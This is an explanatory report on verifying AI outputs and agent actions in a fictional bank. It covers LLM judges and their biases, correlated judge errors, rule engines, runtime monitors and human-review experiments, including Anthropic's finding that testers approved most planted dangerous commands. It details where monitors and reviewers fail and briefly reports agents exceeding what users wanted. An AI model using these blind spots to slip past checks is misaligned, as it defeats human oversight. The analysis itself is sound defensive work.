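The simplest way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and compare the replies. If six replies give 30 days and four give 60, the bank should hold back the answer. But if all ten give the wrong figure of 60, the answer passes the check. That could happen often, since in the Google study of elementary questions, about half of the models' shortfall came from questions they missed on all six tries.

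Repetition also takes much more computation. Ten extra replies to each of the bank's 20,000 daily questions would mean generating 200,000 more answers a day. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for these detectors, reports extra generations separately from the time needed to calculate the final score. A detector can score an answer in milliseconds and still be slow if it has to wait for ten replies first. Some detectors avoid the extra replies by reading the model's internal signals, which a bank with a rented model generally can't access.

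### How well judge models agree with people

A judge model is the most flexible check because it can apply any written criterion, such as "Does every time limit match the fee schedule?" This flexibility also makes its error rate hard to state, because the rate depends on the model, the wording and the task.

Models did poorly in older tests. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested how well six models could find errors in real user conversations, which are closer to business use than most test data. The weakest, Mistral-7B, found only 28% of the errors, and the study concluded that none of the six could serve as a reliable detector without further help.

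Newer LLM judges do much better when they are given the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered 600 difficult exam questions correctly, with the correct answers supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5% across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. Low reasoning effort did not reduce accuracy, so a bank may be able to save money by using it.

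The 96.5% is partly circular. For 553 of the 600 items, the researchers treated the verdict of at least 90% of the combinations as correct, so a mistake shared by nearly all the judges would count as a correct verdict. The researchers also compared the judges with people, who rated about 1,000 sentences for sentiment or toxicity. The judges' average scores differed from the human ones by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, while two widely used toxicity classifiers were off by 0.82 and 1.03.

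Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of the judges' mistakes with a short prompt and 52.4% with a detailed prompt and examples. On items where the judges almost all agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting right answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by accepting wrong ones. The bank needs separate figures for recall and false alarms because rejecting right answers wastes reviewers' time, while accepting wrong ones misleads customers.

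Agreement is highest where the rules are clear. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which concerns research integrity, two judges gave the same decision on 96.3% of 20,548 responses. Three people who labelled 1,000 responses were unanimous on 88.3%. Agreement between the judges and among the people was lowest on requests with a disguised purpose.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had 26 models and three trained examiners grade 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules were silent, the examiners split between two defensible readings, but 22 of the models gave grades that matched or came close to the majority's reading. A bank's policy could have a similar gap if it allows a refund for a customer's "first" overdraft fee without saying whether that means the first ever or the first this year. If the LLM judges all chose one reading, their agreement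 would hide the ambiguity.

Judges are also less reliable across languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a test by Fu and Liu of five judges in 25 languages, in which agreement averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in languages with little training data. A bank that tests its judge only in English therefore learns little about how well the judge will check outputs for Polish-speaking customers.

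### Sensitivity to wording

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often a judge changes its verdict when only the wording of its instructions changes. One instruction asked, "Is this statement factually correct?" and another, "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers tested 25 judges on 880 items. They also repeated each instruction unchanged to subtract the judge's ordinary randomness from the effect of the wording.

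Rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five, and by about 6 points when they gave a yes-or-no verdict on facts. Agreement fell by 3 to 5 points on the other two tasks, in which judges chose between two texts. Once the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the first two losses were clearly large enough to matter. The bank should therefore ask its judge yes-or-no questions about specific faults instead of asking for a quality score.

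One Claude Haiku model gave identical verdicts on facts when it received the same instruction twice, but changed 4.4% of them when the instruction was reworded. The same share of the bank's daily answers would be 880, more than four times the number that are faulty at a 1% fault rate. The bank's simpler answers might produce fewer changes, but a new prompt for the judge still needs the same tests as a new judge.

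An earlier version of the benchmark always put the correct text first when judges compared two texts, so a judge that always chose the first text looked perfect. The team withdrew that version and rebuilt the data set.

### Preference for familiar text

A judge from the Qwen family of models may often prefer Qwen's answers because it is biased or because the answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by comparing how different judges judged the same answers. In 9,312 judgments by four older open-weight families, each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge, word for word, which accounted statistically for much of the effect.

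The same judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. The bank can avoid this problem by having its judge score one answer at a time.

Tests of whether newer models favour themselves or related models when judging answers have had mixed results. *CAREBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges and found modest leniency towards models from their own families. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model used as a medical judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of the bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three did neither.

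Some of the measured bias may reflect poor judgement rather than self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared each judge with others of similar ability. This reduced the apparent self-preference by almost 99% on a set of maths problems, but seven of eleven models still showed a clear self-preference on a general knowledge test. A bank can't use these studies to predict the direction of the bias from a model's brand. Choosing a judge from a different model family than the assistant is an easy precaution, but the bank still has to measure how the pair behaves.

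### Who checks the judge

An LLM judge may give consistent verdicts that are wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that were only weakly related to those of a human panel. People therefore have to label some answers to check a judge, but researchers often skip this step. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a review of papers on language generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

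This would also be expensive for the bank. It needs 100 faulty answers to estimate a recall of 90% to within about 6 percentage points, and at a 1% fault rate staff would have to read about 10,000 answers to find them. The bank could instead plant errors in correct answers, for example by changing "30 days" to "60 days". Planted errors take little work to make, and the bank knows which answers contain them, but the HaluEval results suggest that they may be much easier to catch than natural ones. The bank could start with planted errors and add every real fault that reviewers or customers find.

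### Why several judges can share one blind spot

A natural remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to what a grounding check does. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items in the main test. The formula for the number of independent votes is:

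independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation (φ) of 0.391, on a scale from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. This made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

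People disagreed on many of these items, so errors about plain facts may overlap less. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that averaging the ratings of three different judge models cut the deviation from human ratings by more than a third. Averaging helps when one judge scores too high and another too low, but neither averaging nor voting can correct a mistake that all the judges make.

The same reasoning applies to two checks in a row. If each misses a share m of the faults, the share that both miss is:

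missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

Of the bank's 200 faulty answers a day, two checks that each miss 10% would together miss 2 (1%) if their misses were independent and 20 (10%) if they were identical. With the correlation that Kohli measured, they would miss about 9 (4.5%).

The second check also adds false alarms. If the bank holds an answer whenever either check flags it, and each wrongly flags 5% of sound answers independently, together they would hold almost 10% of sound answers, or about 1,930 a day. A second judge model may not be worth the extra false alarms. Ordinary software that looks up the refund deadline in a database is a better second check to pair with a judge model, because it is unlikely to fail on the same answers.

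### A framework that suspends a model when its score falls

If a check can score every answer, an organisation could also use the scores to decide whether to keep the assistant in service. Dussert built an open-source system called GovLLM on this principle and describes it in *Who judges the judges?* (May 2026). The paper treats compliance as something to measure continuously, because an assessment at launch soon goes out of date.

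A team first chooses criteria, such as privacy and transparency, and gives each a weight and a minimum score. Judge models score the responses. A new model starts in a test zone and enters production only after a person approves it. If its score later drops below the threshold, the software suspends it in quarantine until someone has diagnosed the problem. The design also sends a response to a person when the judges disagree widely about it.

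Dussert's experiments tested four small models as judges, all running on a laptop. Each model answered four yes-or-no questions about each of 49 written cases. Averaged over three orders of the questions, the models' agreement with the expected answers ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, while guessing would give about 50%. Dussert also built the automatic quarantine but did not validate it on data from a live service.

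The best judge's score on privacy fell 25 percentage points when the questions were reordered. The worst judge's explanations matched its verdicts 92.7% of the time, but barely half of those verdicts were right, so a manager who read the explanations might well have trusted wrong verdicts. Assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised agreement to 72.6%. But Dussert chose those assignments and scored them on the same cases, which tends to inflate the result. With about ten cases per criterion, the margin of error is close to 30 percentage points either way.

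Judges this weak shouldn't be able to suspend a service on their own. A change in the judge alone would also trigger the automatic quarantine. A bank that wanted to use the design could therefore choose a stronger judge and rescore its anchors (the fixed set of human-scored answers) before any suspension. It should also send some unanimous verdicts to staff, because Kohli's results show that judges can agree on a wrong answer.

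### Rule engines for agents

A rule engine compares an agent's proposed action with recorded facts and allows it, blocks it or returns it for correction. In a worked example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wants a $989.70 refund to her Mastercard, but she paid for the order with a gift card. The engine finds the original payment in the order's history and rejects the refund. The agent explains the policy, the customer accepts a refund to the gift card, and the second attempt succeeds.

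*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a rule engine on simulated airline customer service with 32 agents working at once. The engine's median decision time was less than a millisecond.

Automated checks help only where the agent's tools would otherwise accept a forbidden action. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added rules to a simulated shop whose tools already rejected most forbidden actions. The agent completed 40 of 64 attempts without the extra rules and 37 with them. The difference could be chance, though a badly written rule that blocked corrected requests contributed to it. The bank's payments software already enforces the £50 cap, so duplicating that rule would add little and could introduce a bug. The 30-day refund window is a better candidate for a check if the payments software doesn't already enforce it.

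Some policies are too vague to enforce with ordinary code, but a language model can apply them. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 23 models as gates on the actions of programming agents. Nineteen made at least 95% of their decisions in less than three seconds. Nine cost no more than 50 US cents per thousand requests, or $10 a day for 20,000 requests. Eight met both the speed and cost limits. The best model scored 98.1 out of 100 for recall minus the false alarm rate. The tests covered programming commands, not payments, and the team was choosing models for its own product.

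Even accurate gates can interrupt an agent often, because the product checks 23 rules before every action. If each rule independently flagged 1% of sound actions by mistake, about 21% of sound actions would trigger at least one false alarm. The bank should therefore measure false alarms for the whole set of rules together.

A bank can write good tests for a refund agent because the right action is often certain. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a test environment with six situations, including an expired refund window, a refund already paid and an order that belongs to someone else. Fixed rules determine whether the agent should pay in full, pay less or escalate. But the environment doesn't test what the agent writes to the customer. An agent could make the correct refund and still tell the customer the wrong deadline, so the bank needs to test both the action and the text.

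### Failures that good scores cannot offset

Lonkar's separate limits for critical errors keep good results elsewhere from hiding a dangerous fault. In *ADMITBench*, a white paper from August 2026, Misra, Vyas and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI systems that advise operators of industrial plants. They argue that a system can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend an action that breaks a procedure or exceeds its authority. ADMITBench therefore evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis.

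Each recommendation has to pass five gates:

1. The record is complete and valid.
2. The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
3. The recommendation addresses the relevant hazard, or hands the decision to someone else.
4. The system has the authority to propose the action, and procedure allows it.
5. A simulation or set of rules predicts no unacceptable physical consequences.

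In ADMITBench, a recommendation that fails any gate gets no overall score. Those that pass get a weighted score, in which permission counts for 20%. An ordinary average with the same weights would give 80% to advice that completely lacked permission but was otherwise perfect, whereas ADMITBench excludes such advice from the ranking. It also accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper recommendations, so a system isn't penalised for caution when the evidence is poor.

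The bank could apply the same rule to its refund agent. If the agent correctly worked out that an £80 charge was a mistake but refunded it without the approval required above £50, the case would fail, however good the explanation. The drawback is that one gate's mistake is enough to fail a sound action. If each of five gates wrongly failed 2% of sound actions, nearly 10% of sound actions would fail overall.

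ADMITBench has a design and working software but does not yet provide evidence about AI systems. The August release covers a chemical reactor and a distillation column, uses rules that the project itself wrote for both, and includes no results for any model. The software always gives the same record the same verdict, but the quality of that verdict depends on the engineers' rules.

### Runtime verification of agents

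Some rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a refund of £80 may be acceptable only if a manager has already approved it, so checking the refund alone can't show whether it is allowed. Runtime verification can check such rules because it compares the sequence of events in a running system with a formal specification.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, tested this approach on an agent that responds to computer incidents. One monitor tracked the history and allowed a repair only if an approval had come within the last six steps and a checkpoint had been saved within the last three. The other checked the destination and content of outgoing reports. Six of the 34 requests were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two of these through, but together they stopped all six without blocking any of the 28 safe requests.

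The two monitors complemented each other because they used different information, unlike Kohli's nine judges, which were all given the same sentences. But Ferrando scripted the requests, so the experiment can't show how often a real agent would attempt something unsafe. In a separate timing test, the framework and one trivial monitor increased the time for a simple operation from about 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds, and a more complex monitor would take longer.

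A second experiment showed how much a monitor's decisions depend on the information it receives. When Ferrando removed the label that linked each approval to its incident, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report on another. It blocked both legitimate reports when it received the reporting requests but not the approvals. At the bank, an approval would likewise have to include the customer's account and the amount, or a manager's approval of one refund could release another customer's refund.

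Ferrando also proves that no unsafe action can take effect if four conditions hold. Every action must pass through the gate, the gate must handle actions one at a time, it must reject every unsafe one, and any failure of the gate must block the action. The first condition applies to every check, since a check can act only on what passes through it. Because of the fourth, the bank's automated refunds will stop whenever the monitor breaks down, and staff will have to issue refunds until someone repairs it.

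## Experiments on people who review AI output

When an automated check flags an answer, or an agent proposes a refund above its limit, the bank passes the case to an employee. In the earlier cost calculations, we assumed this person would catch 80% of the faults. In experiments, reviewers have caught as few as one in seven dangerous commands in some settings and most of an AI system's mistakes in others.

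### Four forms of human review

"Human review" can mean any of four jobs, which make different demands on the people who do them.

| Form of review | Example at the bank | Time | Knowledge | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | A clerk approves every refund above £50 | About a minute each, while the customer waits | Refund policy and the customer's records | To refuse the payment |
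| Reviewing a sample | An analyst reads 100 answers a day after delivery | Under two hours a day | The fee schedule and a written definition of a fault | To have an answer corrected |
| Handling escalations | A specialist takes over messages about hardship | Perhaps 20 minutes each | Options and exceptions that the model's documents may leave out | To decide the case |
| Supervising with power to stop | A duty manager watches the refund agent's totals and alarms | A person on duty whenever the agent runs | What normal operation looks like and how the fallback works | To suspend the agent without asking anyone |

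A clerk who approves each refund can stop a wrong one before the bank pays it. An analyst who reads a sample of outputs usually finds a fault after the customer has acted on it, which mainly helps protect later customers. A service that never closes runs for 168 hours a week, so supervising it takes five people working 40 hours each. That makes supervision more expensive than it seems when one manager can watch thousands of conversations.

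The number of escalations depends on more than the system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On 20,000 answers a day, that gap would mean 1,920 extra reviews, or 32 hours of reading at a minute each.

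In most of the experiments, people judge one output at a time, so the results reveal little about whether a duty manager would notice an alarm or dare to act on it.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that tested for automation bias in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

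Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The score covers all six cases, only three of which had errors in the advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the group given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors.

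Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted it. The physicians' training didn't make them immune to flawed advice, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because both groups had received it. The trial also can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because all participants had access to AI advice.

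An older trial, published in 2024, did include physicians working without AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how 50 generalists and emergency physicians worked through similar cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Access to the model therefore helped very little, which suggests that people can also go wrong by ignoring a model when it is right.

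Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals became less accurate than their own baseline when the AI was wrong. Expertise offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not use a language model, and the first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

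Physicians may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics, where researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments. Software could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests the physicians didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but the researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have caught one.

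### Law students who could check the source

Reviewers did better in a legal experiment where each AI recommendation came with the evidence for it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles where the debtor never responds and the court has only the creditor's documents. The case files average about 55 pages. The team built an assistant that checks whether a file meets seven legal requirements and highlights the passages it relied on.

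The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. The students had 80 minutes of training, then up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 26% less time. The published rates imply that aided students caught 75 of the 89 defects in the files they read, and unaided students 67 of 89. Aided students caught 17 of the 18 cases where the creditor asked for more than the original complaint allowed, compared with 11 for unaided students. But they caught 12 of the 19 faulty addresses, one fewer than unaided students.

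The assistant's mistakes occurred naturally, and the students caught most of them. They still accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were more accurate than unaided students or the assistant alone, although their advantage over the assistant alone was small enough to be due to chance.

The time reviewers have may matter as much as the software. The court's own attorneys spend about four minutes on a case. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court rejected none, though six had defects serious enough to require rejection. In the experiment, students with ten minutes and a checklist but no AI rejected 8 of 11 cases with such defects. They also rejected 18% of the cases without a serious defect, so some of their success came from being stricter.

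Worledge and colleagues suggest using such assistants where checking an answer is quicker than finding it. That includes fee questions if the clerk sees the right passage beside the answer, but not advice on whether a customer can afford a loan, because the clerk would have to redo most of the work to check it.

### Programmers and faults that pass the tests

Computer code seems easier to review than medical advice, because the reviewer can run it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on how much this helps. Participants supervised a programming agent that wrote one function per task. Some functions were correct, some had a blatant defect that made the supplied tests fail, and some passed those tests but had a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, question the agent, or try their own inputs.

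*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises a controlled study in which 36 participants reviewed AI output. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault. A bank clerk reviewing an AI answer that gives a 60-day refund deadline for overdraft fees could make the same mistake if she checked only that the number was in the fee schedule, and not that it applied to overdraft fees.

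### What people do with permission requests

The largest experiment on approvals comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask most users for permission before running commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most of those requests with an automated check. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

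Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). If the bank's reviewers did no better than the testers, reading a flagged fee answer would save about £1.05 on average, barely more than the £1 it costs.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the software check missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%. People who perform much worse than software can still be worth combining with it, provided that they catch what it misses.

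The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with access to a live payments system. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were obviously dangerous. The result is good evidence that routine approvals can fail badly, but it is a poor estimate of how often a trained clerk would approve a wrong refund.

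Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests may deserve approval.

Suppose the bank's agent requests 1,000 refunds, of which 10 are wrong. A perfect reviewer approves 990, or 99%. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random approves fewer, 97%, but on average catches less than one of the ten errors. The bank can tell which reviewer is catching errors only by including requests it knows are wrong.

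The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, which is some evidence that they don't approve everything by reflex. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of attention.

Frequent requests also encourage people to turn the control off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests disabled. A bank clerk who has to approve every £2 refund may also want to turn off the requests.

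Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of experienced users. Newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, and that good oversight requires the ability to intervene but not approval of every action.

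That reading is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that someone averted a danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who found the tool frustrating may also have stopped using it before they became experienced. Interrupting a payment is useful only if it happens before the money leaves.

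### Attempts to make reviewers better

Several teams have tried to reduce undue trust by changing what reviewers see. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average rating given by three language models from different families.

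Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light may work less well outside the trial, because models can make the same natural mistake, as Kohli's judges did. A green light would then make the reviewer more confident in it.

Another approach is to show the evidence and withhold the AI's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this with people checking facts, on examples where the model was unsure. When the model's hidden verdict was right, people who saw only its evidence and search results were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a baseline group without the evidence. When the model was wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference too small to rule out chance. This was the only form of help that improved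 accuracy when the model was right without reducing it when the model was wrong. Some other displays helped more when the model was right, but lowered accuracy so much when it was wrong that overall accuracy didn't rise.

Showing people the model's possible answers worked less well in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). Participants saw the model's top two answers on 122 items where it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The same imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. The bank could do something similar by asking a clerk "What is the deadline for overdraft fees?" and having software compare her reply with the draft.

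Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer doesn't settle what to do if the two disagree. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out that a clinician who decides first and then checks the AI would still have to choose which to trust. An organisation could send disagreements to a second person, but someone would still have to do the whole task before the AI saved any time.

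*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that written explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts that make people stop and think while judging AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. A prompt about assumptions led to more accurate judgements than a "what if" prompt, but the effect was small.

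The evidence on workload comes from Anthropic's study of dangerous commands. Testers caught about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the natural explanation, though testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The bank could test for fatigue among its own staff by moving some clerks to other work after 40 approvals and comparing their catch rates with those of clerks who carry on.

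The bank would need to plant errors to measure those rates. If it mixed 50 wrong refunds into a month's requests and clerks refused 40, their estimated catch rate would be 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Software would have to block any planted refund that a clerk approved. The trials used planted errors only to measure people's performance, so they don't show whether the practice would keep reviewers alert over time. Errors were also much more common in the trials than they are at the bank. A physician who sees three wrong recommendations in six cases has more reason to become suspicious than a clerk who sees one in a hundred.

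### False assurance and blame

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies and argues that they rely on people for oversight that the evidence suggests they can't provide. When an agency worried about a faulty algorithm adds a human reviewer, the reviewer's presence makes the algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. If the reviewer then misses its errors, the public suffers the harm that the policy was meant to prevent, and the agency can blame a front-line employee for a decision made much higher up.

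Lawton and colleagues call such an employee a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. They describe how this could happen to clinicians under UK law. A patient who sues the software developer has to identify and prove a defect in a complex product, which is difficult and expensive. A negligence claim against the clinician is easier. The hospital may pay the damages, but only after the clinician is found to be at fault, even if she had little control over the software and no way to understand its recommendation.

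Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and the public would review that case before adoption. The fictional bank would therefore test clerks on planted refunds before approving the refund agent, and would refuse or redesign the use if they missed too many.

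Defenders of human review can answer that people and machines catch different errors. The legal experiment and some of Anthropic's data support this. An earlier version of the company's automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions as they happened, and others were discovered afterwards. Anthropic concluded that the check could not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. However, the 52 cases can't include actions that nobody noticed, so they overstate how often people notice such actions.

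The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that software missed, which is strong counter-evidence. The law students probably did better in part because they had the case files and time to read them, while the testers were clicking through requests in the middle of another job. As with Ferrando's two monitors, it probably matters most that the reviewer has different information from the software. A clerk who can phone the customer may learn that someone else made the disputed payment, which the bank's records would not show.

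The other defence is accountability. A customer can ask a person for reasons and challenge them, and an employer can retrain or discipline someone who didn't do the job. Lawton and colleagues accept part of this. They think clinicians should be much more comfortable taking liability for decisions where they have "genuine understanding and agency", for example when the AI predicts the results of several treatments and the doctor and patient choose between them.

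But the person held to account needn't be the one who clicked "approve". A manager who gives a clerk 400 refunds a day limits how carefully she can read them, and should answer for that. If she approves a wrong refund, the bank's log should show how many she had already handled that day, how long she had for this one and which records were on her screen. An investigator needs those details to tell whether she was careless or had been given an impossible job.

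## Records from systems in use

An investigator can reconstruct a wrong refund or a wrong answer about fees only if the bank's software recorded enough detail at the time.

### What one log entry holds

Suppose the customer who asked about her £12 charge received the answer with the wrong 60-day deadline. A useful log entry for that answer might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Case number and time | 48213, Wednesday, 21:14 |
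| Input | Her question, and the fact that she was logged in |
| Sources | The passage on card disputes from the February fee schedule, and her recent transactions |
| Versions | The model's name and settings, and version 14 of the standing instructions |
| Output | The draft, and the text she received |
| Check results | Number check passed, grounding check passed |
| User reaction | Thumbs up |
| Later correction | Day 41: complaint upheld, because the real deadline was 30 days |

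The answer passed both checks and the customer was happy with it, so nobody learned of the fault until she tried to claim her money. The sources recorded in the log show that the search found the passage on card disputes and missed the one on overdraft fees. Staff can then look up every other overdraft answer that relied on the same passage and write to those customers. If the log held only questions and answers, they would have to reread thousands of conversations. The complaints software also has to store the case number so that staff can connect a complaint on day 41 to the answer that caused it.

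Duke University's hospitals keep a similar log for Scout, a tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites a source for each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. Each prompt that staff save for reuse has its own identifier. The log records every use of a saved prompt, along with the response, citations, cost, response time and feedback, so the team can trace who may have received a faulty answer. After a security review, the team began sending prompts and responses to a separate protected log system at Duke as well, which made the audit trail independently verifiable.

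Software often writes the log separately so that a logging failure doesn't hold up answers, but this means the assistant can run for hours without leaving any record. The bank can catch this by comparing the number of answers sent each hour with the number of log entries.

### From a sample to an alert that someone answers

To estimate how often answers are wrong, staff need a random sample of records, or one weighted by risk and later corrected for that weighting. They can choose records more freely when looking for new kinds of fault. *MATRI* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a maternal health assistant, in which reviewers set aside greetings and duplicates, then looked for missed emergencies, needless escalations, calculation errors and slow replies. The team didn't use these reviews to estimate an error rate. Removing duplicates would distort such an estimate, because a wrong answer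 that 300 people received would count once.

A dashboard helps only when someone is looking at it. To turn it into an alert, the bank has to choose a figure to track, set a limit, such as 1,270 flagged answers in a day, and decide who receives the message. It could go to the duty manager and, if she hasn't acknowledged it within 15 minutes, to the assistant's owner. Attaching a few of the flagged answers would let the manager start reading them at once. In slides on the National Academies website, a speaker writes that monitoring in practice often amounts to "Dashboards no one has staff to act on". That is an opinion, but a bank can check whether it applies by setting off a test alert on a Sunday.

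*Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how one hospital team handled reports. Clinicians could rate each answer from 1 to 10 and select a reason, such as an omission. The team sorted incidents as they arrived, prioritised critical ones, and reviewed them at monthly meetings. If the fictional bank relied on monthly meetings alone, it would send 600,000 answers between reviews.

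Clinicians gave less feedback once the hospital assistant was in routine use, and Griot and colleagues concluded that the hospital also needed automated monitoring. A fall in complaints may therefore mean only that people have stopped reporting faults.

### What monitoring found

User ratings can also make a system look better than it is. Stanford's hospitals opened ChatEHR, a tool for questioning patient records, to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) took a 10% sample of its first 16,427 conversations, which contained 719 summaries. They split each summary into separate claims and checked them against the patient's record. The average summary had 1.60 claims that contradicted the record and 0.73 that the record didn't support. Half of the summaries had no more than one such claim.

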